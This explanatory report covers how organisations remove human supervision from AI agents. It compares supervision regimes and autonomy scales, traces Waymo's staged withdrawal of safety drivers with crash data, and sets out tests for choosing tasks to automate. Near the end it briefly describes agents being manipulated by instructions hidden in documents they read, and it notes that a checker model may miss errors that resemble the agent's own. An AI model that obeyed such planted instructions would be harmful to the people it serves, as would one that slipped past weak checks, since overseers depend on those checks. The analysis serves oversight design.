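# Removing human supervision from AI agents in professional work, stage by stage

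## What human supervision of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending a message or paying out money. Human supervision consists of the checks people make on those actions and the resulting work. Agents now write software, renew prescriptions and handle legal claims, and the organisations that run them are removing these checks one at a time. To follow that process, readers need to know which checks exist, what each can catch, and what people mean by an agent's "level" of autonomy.

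Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and presents two current definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own steps and use of tools. A workflow in which a person wrote every step and the model only fills in the text would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a broader definition, which covers any software that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) excludes tools that only auto-complete code, and this report does the same. The exclusion matters for supervision because a wrong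 answer does harm only if someone uses it, whereas an action such as a wrong payment has already happened by the time anyone reviews it.

### Seven supervision regimes

A supervision regime is a rule for which of an agent's actions or outputs a person checks, and when. For example, a retailer might use an agent to handle refunds, with a clerk supervising it. When a customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived cracked, the agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, decides how much to refund, instructs the payment system and emails the customer. The retailer could choose from seven regimes, ordered roughly from tightest to loosest.

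Under *per-action approval*, the agent stops before every step so the clerk can approve or refuse it. The clerk sees each database query, the payment and the email before it happens, and can stop any of them. This interrupts the clerk repeatedly over one kettle, and many products require approval less often. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Three that work through a programmer's command line required confirmation before editing files or running commands. Four browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying.

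With *plan approval*, the clerk reads the agent's plan (confirm the purchase, refund the full price to the original card, apologise) and approves it once. This stops a wrong approach, such as offering store credit to someone entitled to money, but not a mistake in carrying out the plan, such as paying $800. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who says that no plan captures everything intended, that the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and that the guesses show up only in the finished work.

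With *output review before release*, the clerk catches the $800 refund. The agent does all the work but holds the payment and the email in a queue until the clerk has read them. The clerk no longer sees the steps the agent takes, so nobody notices if it opened the wrong customer's file, and refusing the refund would not undo that.

In *review afterwards*, the agent pays refunds before the clerk checks them. Each morning the clerk reads through all of the previous day's refunds, and can ask the customer for $720 back and correct the agent's instructions. How much of the first error the review can undo depends on whether the action is reversible. Review more reliably limits how long the same error repeats.

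*Sampling* means that the clerk checks only a random share of refunds, say one in 50. Common errors still turn up quickly, but rare ones take much longer. If the agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, the clerk checks a wrong one on average once in every 50,000 refunds (1,000 × 50), and still has to recognise the error.

Under *escalation only*, the agent completes ordinary cases alone and passes a case to the clerk when it meets a condition such as an amount over $500 or a missing order number. The clerk sees the $800 refund and can stop it, but doesn't see an $80 refund to the wrong person. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

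The loosest regime is *none*, in which nobody looks at refunds in normal operation. Only a log and, usually, an off switch remain. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined, but no documented way to stop four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so a clerk who spots a run of bad refunds may have to halt the good ones too.

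A retailer can combine these by letting refunds under $50 through unsupervised, checking a sample of mid-sized refunds and approving each large one. The order is also not strict, because sampling payments before release stops some that a full review the next morning would be too late to stop.

An automated check can also replace a person's. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that its coding agent would by default stop asking subscribers on most plans to approve each action. Instead, an automated check reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Some users had already stopped approving actions one by one. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reported on Anthropic's own usage study, new users of Claude Code let every action through in about 20%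 of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

### Sheridan's account of supervisory control

Engineers met the same problem decades ago in aircraft, power stations and undersea vehicles, when operators stopped working the controls and began overseeing a computer that worked them. This is called supervisory control, and Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the standard account of it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares it to managing staff, where the supervisor gives general directions and the subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

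The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps. *Planning* is deciding what the computer should do and when to shut it down. *Teaching* (called "instructing" in the 1984 text) is putting the plan into a form the computer can carry out. *Monitoring* is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments, and *intervening* is interrupting it to stop a task or deal with an emergency. *Learning* is using experience to improve the next plan. The steps repeat at different speeds. The supervisor monitors and adjusts continuously, gives new instructions some time after an intervention, and applies lessons to the plan only at long intervals.

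For the refund agent, planning produces the returns policy and the spending limit, and teaching produces the written instructions. Under per-action approval, the clerk monitors every step and can intervene in it, so removing approval weakens these two stages. If the clerk reviews output before release, both still happen, but later, since the clerk can still refuse the payment. If the clerk reviews cases only afterwards, or only a sample of them, it is too late to intervene in the case at hand, and the review serves mostly for learning. Under escalation, the clerk can still intervene but no longer monitors, because the agent's rules determine when the clerk looks. With no supervision at all, planning and teaching still happen, perhaps only once, and learning happens if somebody reads the log.

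Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that agents force this shift. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each reply would cancel the time saved, and checking only overall patterns would be too coarse to protect a colleague's confidence, for example. They propose that the leader write down rules, values and escalation conditions beforehand, inspect the logs afterwards, and revise. In their view, this is difficult because human delegation relies on shared understanding. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why a rule matters, and judge from the answer whether they do. An agent's answer doesn't guarantee how it will behave later, so the manager has to write out what a person would have understood without being told. At the retailer, somebody has to anticipate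 a customer returning a gift because the recipient has died.

Two studies show how programmers supervise agents. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw their supervision as a diagram. The diagrams differed from Sheridan's cycle in four ways. Initial teaching had merged into planning, because a plan written in plain language already instructs the agent. Learning had become updating the files that guide the agent in later tasks. Checking finished work, which Sheridan included in monitoring, had become a separate stage. The developers also added a waiting stage, in which they did something else while the agent worked. The researchers then coded 30 online discussions among developers and found that 366 of 1,114 relevant excerpts concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. These counts agree with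 the diagrams, although what people write about is a poor measure of how they spend their time.

However, a developer can be a reviewer in name only and leave the checking to tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work, and found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Neither study covers work outside software, and a refund or a prescription can seldom be checked with a test that takes seconds.

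### Autonomy scales

People often compress all this into a number. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and his colleague Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. The best-known descendant comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014. The current version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six:

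- Level 0, no driving automation: the human does all the driving.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system handles either steering or speed.
- Level 2, partial automation: the system handles both, and the driver watches the road throughout.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all the driving under stated conditions, and the human takes over on request.
- Level 4, high automation: within its stated conditions the system also copes when something fails.
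- Level 5, full automation: the same, wherever and whenever a person could drive.

Constant human supervision ends between Levels 2 and 3. The line between Levels 3 and 4 has been harder to draw, and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between them first among that year's changes. The level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so one car can operate at several levels. It describes how the feature is designed, not how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. Similarly, a Level 4 test car stays at Level 4 when a safety driver is on board to watch and take over when needed.

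The scale that other researchers most often borrow for agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which grades an agent by the role left to its user. At level 1, the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a *consultant*, who gives preferences and expertise when the agent asks. The user can request changes but may be unable to take control directly. At level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential step. At level 5, the user is an *observer*, who can read a log and use an emergency off switch.

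The label "approver" is easy to confuse with per-action approval, the tightest of the seven regimes. The approver is one step from the top of this scale because that user gives approval only occasionally.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out a third scale, for use at ExxonMobil. Its five levels describe what an agent is permitted to do, separate from what it is technically able to do. At A1 a person calls the agent for single tasks, and at A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but no longer oversee the steps, and at A5 they set policy and leave the agent to run.

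### Where the scales disagree

Applying the last two sets of definitions to the refund agent gives something like this:

| Regime | Level in Feng and colleagues | Level in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 1 | A3 |
| Plan approval | 2 or 3 | A3 or A4 |
| Output review before release | 4 | A3 |
| Review afterwards | 5 | A3 if the payment is reversible, otherwise A4 |
| Sampling | 5 | A3 if the payment is reversible, otherwise A4 |
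| Escalation only | 4 | A4 |
| None | 5 | A5 |

Some of these placements are debatable, but the pattern does not depend on them. The user-role scale measures only what a user can do while the agent is running. A retailer whose clerk reads every refund the next morning therefore gets the same 5 as one where nobody reads any, and a higher number than one whose clerk sees only escalated cases. The ExxonMobil scale, by contrast, does not distinguish human approval from other safeguards. An action qualifies for A3 if a person approves it, if it is reversible, or if some other safeguard limits the damage. The retailer could stop having a person approve each payment, rely on getting money back afterwards, and still report A3.

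The same level number can mean different amounts of supervision on different scales. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its six levels for data-analysis agents on the SAE's levels for driving automation. At its level 3 a person supervises throughout, whereas at SAE Level 3 the driver may stop watching.

Real products rarely sit at one level. Staufer and colleagues used the five user roles to rate OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Perplexity's browser Comet at 4 to 5. They rated HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, at 1 to 3 while a person is configuring the agent and at 5 once it runs on automatic triggers. Translating between scales was also difficult. To enter the index, an agent needed "intermediate" autonomy on another research group's scale, meaning it does most tasks alone and relies on a person for critical decisions.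 The index equates this with level 2, the collaborator, although the wording sounds much more like level 4, the approver. Kevin Feng co-wrote both the five-role scale and the index.

Measuring the autonomy level by experiment also confuses how much help an agent needs with how much supervision it has. Feng and colleagues suggest running an agent alone, then adding human help round by round until it reaches a set accuracy. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent that pays refunds without supervision would get a low autonomy level on this test if it got many of them wrong.

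*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to what the retailer needs. It defines each level by the rights a system exercises without a human at the moment of action, such as using tools, acting or delegating. The organisation picks a level for each class of task by balancing expected harm against the cost of review. An outsider would learn more from a record of the class of task, the check and the date the check ended than from any of these numbers.

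### Action, result and responsibility

Taking the human "out of the loop" can mean several things. A retailer may stop requiring a clerk to approve each of an agent's actions but still have the clerk read every refund before the money goes out, which keeps the result under human control. Conversely, a clerk may approve each query, payment and email as it comes up while nobody checks whether the customer should have had a refund. Human supervision of the result ends only when nobody reads finished refunds, before or after payment.

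Neither step settles who answers for a wrong refund. Dropping a check does not hand over responsibility, although Zhu and colleagues combine the two at their level 4, where supervision ends and people "delegate full responsibility and become onlookers". At A5 on Zheng and colleagues' scale, nobody supervises the agent, but the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that whoever set the agent to work is morally, though not necessarily legally, answerable for what it does, even when not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand.

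Some rules rely on human checks to keep people accountable. Singapore's framework for agents, which the government announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, does this by defining significant checkpoints at which a human must approve. An organisation that later removes those checkpoints needs another way to keep people accountable. Responsibility can also lapse without anyone deciding that it should. Sheridan, in *Automation*, counts its "diffusion and abandonment" among the ways automation estranges people from their work. This can happen more easily when an organisation buys its agent from another company. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform provider such as HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will make of the platform, while the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. A wrong refund can therefore involve two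 companies, each able to explain only part of what happened.

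## How self-driving cars lost their safety drivers

Self-driving taxis are the longest-running case of companies removing human supervision from an AI system that does paid work. At first every car had a safety driver at the wheel, who, in Sheridan's terms, monitored and intervened. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, now runs taxis with no one in the driver's seat. It removed its safety drivers in stages, first changing who could ride without one, and later where, how fast and in what weather the cars could go.

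### Waymo's stages

Waymo went through the stages in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, and then repeated them in San Francisco.

| Stage | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public ride with a safety driver | April 2017 | August 2021 |
| Employees ride with nobody at the wheel | Autumn 2017 | March 2022 |
| A limited group of the public does so | 2019 | Late 2022 |
| Anyone in the area can do so | October 2020 | June 2024 |

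Employees were sensible first passengers because they knew the system, could describe a fault precisely and had agreed to take part in a test. The stages overlapped. When Waymo opened a paid service in Phoenix in December 2018, it still used safety drivers, although employees had begun riding without them more than a year earlier.

The early driverless stages were small. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, lists Waymo's mileage by year. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. Starting small put few people at risk, but it also produced little evidence about the cars' safety. At the crash rate of human drivers in Phoenix, 74,000 miles would result in about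 a third of one police-reported crash on average.

Once anyone could ride, Waymo widened the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which its cars may drive unsupervised. It began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in November 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes*. It expanded to new cities more quickly, and by March 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles in 10 cities, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). On 1 September it extended the service to Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing the total to 13 metropolitan areas. Bloomberg estimated that more than 1,200 of the cars were in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver, where they will have to drive in snow, as reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

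By October the fleet had reached about 4,000 vehicles. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. That month Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By comparison, the step from employees to the general public took about three years in Phoenix.

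### The crash in Tempe

Fatal crashes can happen even at the stage that looks safest, when a safety driver is at the wheel to correct the car's mistakes. On 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The car belonged to Uber, the ride-hailing company, and had a safety driver in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber relied on the safety driver for emergency braking and had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own system was in control. The safety driver was streaming a television programme on a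 phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down before hitting her.

Investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had made this failure more likely. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It rarely looked at the recordings from cameras inside the cars, which could have shown managers what the drivers were doing. It also had no adequate protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

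A person was in Uber's car throughout, but for several seconds nobody was supervising it. Uber would still have recorded those miles as supervised. This was worse because Uber had removed automatic protection, assuming the person would provide it. An organisation can make the same mistake if it drops an agent's spending limit because a clerk approves the agent's payments.

The investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. California already had a permit system, and it has since tightened it.

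### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three permits, which a manufacturer must obtain in order:

- Testing with a safety driver. The manufacturer must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode before it can move on.
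- Driverless testing. It must drive another 50,000 miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel.
- Deployment. It can operate outside a testing programme, including commercially.

Each testing stage requires 500,000 miles for heavy trucks and 10,000 for low-speed vehicles. Applicants must also describe their safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The DMV reviews it and may consult outside experts, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley.

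The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have more than a one-in-three chance of finishing a stage without a police-reported crash. Sidley points out that California is the only state to require a set number of test miles, despite research finding that it takes hundreds of millions of miles or more to demonstrate safety. The requirement screens out companies with little road experience, but most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

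After a company deploys driverless cars, the California DMV can still limit its fleet size and the locations, speeds or weather conditions in which the cars drive when public safety requires it. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car commits a traffic violation. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged that the car had put people in danger.

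Carrying passengers needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which also grants it in stages. A company can first carry passengers free with a safety driver, then charge them, then carry them free without a driver, and finally charge for driverless rides. Driverless rides therefore start free, even if the company already charges for rides with a safety driver. In a filing with the commission, Waymo dates its four approvals to July 2019, February 2022, November 2022 and August 2023, just over four years from first to last.

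### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo repeatedly changes its software under the same operating permits. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo says that it evaluates every new combination of software and hardware before release. The aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". To check for this, Waymo sorts possible hazards into types, sets acceptance criteria and tests the new version against those criteria.

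The tests cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. A car could fail the first because a sensor has no backup, the second because it misjudges a cyclist, and the third because staff respond badly when it gets stuck. The safety case describes the system, explains the methods and measures, presents the test results and examines whether the approval process itself is suitable. A 2020 Waymo paper adds that approval applies to a particular area and set of conditions, and rests on engineering judgement as well as test results.

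In one test of driving behaviour, Waymo compares how well its software avoids collisions with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can test a release against deadly situations without waiting for them to occur on the road, but the results depend on how faithfully the simulation reproduces those situations.

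Waymo sets the acceptance criteria and decides whether it has met them. The crash record can be used to check those decisions only afterwards, and a new software version starts with no road record of its own. The record also mostly combines all the versions that have driven without a safety driver, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few crashes to compare. Waymo doesn't treat a lower crash rate as proof that a release is "safe enough", and bases that judgement on the safety case.

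### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. To compare their crashes with those of human drivers, the company needs to know how often people would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. It estimates this in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from state records for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
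2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo's own rate is of the second kind, so the human rate has to be too.
3. For injury crashes, it allows for the 32% that, on a federal estimate, people never report to the police. Every 68 reported crashes become 100. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.
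4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have higher crash rates.

The data on Waymo's own crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

This benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates rise sharply after midnight. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used hourly traffic data to compare 127 million driverless miles with human driving at the same places and hours (*Do time of day and day of week matter*). The last column of the table gives their results, with 95% confidence intervals.

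| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction, to June 2026 | Reduction matched for place and time, to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 90% (78–100%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 86% (80–93%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% (77–88%) |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. If that human benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

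The night-time figures are also evidence against the suspicion that Waymo chooses easy hours. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the fleet does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do. Waymo estimates that it avoided 359 injury crashes over the 127 million miles, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

The reductions vary by type of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, written when Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. They found no type of crash in which Waymo was worse by a statistically significant margin. The company's 2026 figures show a much smaller reduction, 48%, in rear-end injury crashes, in which a car can be hit even if it drives perfectly.

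The IIHS study is a check from outside Waymo, although it too relies on the company's own mileage. Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each crash involving a self-driving car between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This avoided the need to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. They counted 22% of the 736 crashes as reportable, including those they marked "maybe". Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

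The overall reductions match even though the benchmarks for human drivers differ widely. The IIHS benchmark is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 3.77. The gap is wider in San Francisco, where the rates are 1.27 and 6.71. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figures cover the whole urban area and Waymo's give most weight to the busiest streets. The reductions still match because the IIHS study also excluded many of Waymo's minor crashes.

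The choice matters more for individual cities. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds than human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the study had little data, their crash rate was 3% higher. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one city's percentage.

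### What critics dispute

One objection is that many of the cars are empty, so they have nobody inside to injure and will have a lower injury rate even if they drive no better. Hawkins reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, made this point in a letter to the US Senate. The effect shows up in the IIHS study, where 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

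Waymo accepts that empty cars explain part of the benefit, but says that its figures include injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag point is stronger, because crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes. That would be hard to explain if empty seats accounted for most of the improvement.

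The campaign group also objected that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the trillions of miles Americans drive each year. The objection doesn't apply to injuries, because the certainty of the result depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars would be expected to have, and human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance. The objection is sound for deaths. Drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six over their 271 million miles, so a reduction would be statistically clear only if they had been in one or none. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

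Researchers also disagree about which human drivers self-driving cars should be compared with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider that average a legitimate baseline but say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Researchers at Hunter College and Open Plans, a New York campaign group, argued that a robotaxi should be compared with professional drivers. In July 2026 they reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but they have since retracted that safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026).

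The case for comparing robotaxis with professional drivers still stands without the retracted number. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* still asks regulators to require that comparison, though it describes Waymo's early record as encouraging. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes. If robotaxis mostly replace taxi rides, passengers need this comparison, but nobody has yet made it reliably.

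Gizmodo pointed out that nearly all of Waymo's record comes from city streets, while about a quarter of human driving takes place on highways. This doesn't bias the result, because the benchmark leaves out freeways too. City streets are also more dangerous, since Waymo found that human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile there as on freeways. But the published crash reductions don't cover snow or the freeway driving that Waymo began offering in November 2025. Waymo expanded to both without a crash record in those conditions to compare with that of human drivers.

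Finally, a crash count leaves out harm that involves no crash. Hawkins described a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. A safety driver would have moved the car, a task that was easy to overlook while someone was there to do it. Such incidents rarely appear in the federal crash data. California's new rules address them by letting emergency officials close an area to self-driving cars and giving companies two minutes to direct their fleets out of it.

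### Tesla, New York and London

Tesla started with paying passengers in June 2025, when it opened a small robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). This monitor was a weaker check than a safety driver because they had no pedals and could do little more than stop the car. Remote staff could also watch the cars and potentially intervene. In December 2025 Tesla tested cars in Austin with nobody inside, and in January 2026 it began carrying some passengers without a monitor. At first, only a few cars in the fleet ran without one.

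Tesla went from a monitored public service to unmonitored rides in about seven months, while Waymo took about three and a half years in Phoenix to go from its first public rides with a safety driver to driverless rides for anyone. The difference in speed doesn't show that Tesla moved too soon, because customers had already used and supervised its software in their own cars for years, and Waymo had already shown that a driverless service could work. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's early performance in Austin as strong.

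Outsiders can't check this as they can check Waymo's record. Companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator, but not the miles they drove, and ten crashes could be a very good record or a very bad one depending on the distance. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies don't, which makes it impossible to know how often the other companies' vehicles crash.

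In New York, Waymo did not get past testing with a safety driver. From August 2025, the city let it run eight cars, provided each had a driver at the wheel and carried no passengers. Nessen reported no crashes in the trial, but the permit expired in March 2026, and the state's governor withdrew support for a bill that would have allowed Waymo to operate outside the city. The lack of crashes was weak evidence of safety because the trial had so few cars, and the decision depended on more than safety. Open Plans, for example, also objects to the extra traffic that robotaxis would bring.

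Uber, which had run the test car in Tempe, launched London's first self-driving service on 3 September 2026, with safety drivers in its 15 cars. The cars are driven by software from Wayve, a British company. An article from Bangor University connects the drivers' position to a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*: automation leaves people with the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that keeps them in practice. As Wayve's software improves, its safety drivers will drive less and may be less prepared when they have to take over. Unlike the inattention in Tempe, this problem can affect a driver who is watching the road.

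Regulators will help determine when Uber and Wayve can remove their safety drivers in London. At launch, no vehicle had completed the approval process for driverless passenger services in Britain, and Transport for London had not yet published the guidance that operators will need.

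## Choosing the work to release and setting its limits

A robotaxi's operating domain consists mostly of streets, speeds and weather. A professional agent's domain has more parts, because the same agent might read a file, email a customer and move money within a minute. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks describe the domain by use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure, and list the actions the agent may and may not take. For the retailer's refund agent, the domain might be refunds of up to $20 on household goods, to the original card, within 30 days of purchase. Utah limits an agent that renews prescriptions to a list of permitted drugs.

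Before drawing these limits, an organisation has to choose the task. Five tests help with that choice.

### Five tests for a task

Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that the most important test is whether someone can undo the action, because an error that can be undone is only a setback. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which isn't. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes along these lines. They rate drafting as fully reversible, merging code as semi-reversible and moving funds as irreversible. They rate changes to access permissions as both irreversible and "risk-amplifying", since such changes can increase the damage from later errors.

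*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reports an audit of 63 public artefacts in which tool controls and action records were far easier to inspect than recovery arrangements. Better recovery arrangements may exist out of public view, but a buyer should still test an undo procedure before relying on it.

Someone also has to be able to check the result cheaply, without relying on the agent's own account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives database fields, test results and transaction receipts as examples of independent evidence. A goal such as making a document accurate has no single check, so part of it still needs human judgement. A second AI model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

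ρ = (share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses) ÷ (share of independently planted errors that it misses)

A ratio of 1 means the checker's mistakes are independent of the agent's. If a checker misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3. If the agent also gets 2% of cases wrong, undetected errors make up 0.6% of all cases, three times the 0.2% that would be estimated from the planted errors. Ghanem expects ratios above 1 when the agent and the checker come from the same model family. This is still a hypothesis, although Ghanem cites a study in which models' errors became more alike as the models improved.

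Errors that take longer to show do more damage. An agent that handles 200 cases a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes two errors a day, so the organisation has two to correct if it notices after a day and 180 if it notices after 90 days. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Agents* that errors in data systems can spread silently from one stage to the next. Other people may have acted on an incorrect entry before anyone corrects it.

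It also matters whom an error harms. A retailer that refunds too much loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to find the error. If it wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money, and the retailer may never hear about it. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, therefore includes harm to clients, employees and society in its assessment.

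Finally, outsiders may be able to manipulate the agent through what it reads, for example by hiding instructions in a bill. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that customer-service agents take refund disputes from anyone who writes in, and that a growing share of those requests come from other agents. An error rate measured on honest customers is a poor guide to this risk, because a fraudster who finds the one request in 1,000 that fools the agent can send it repeatedly.

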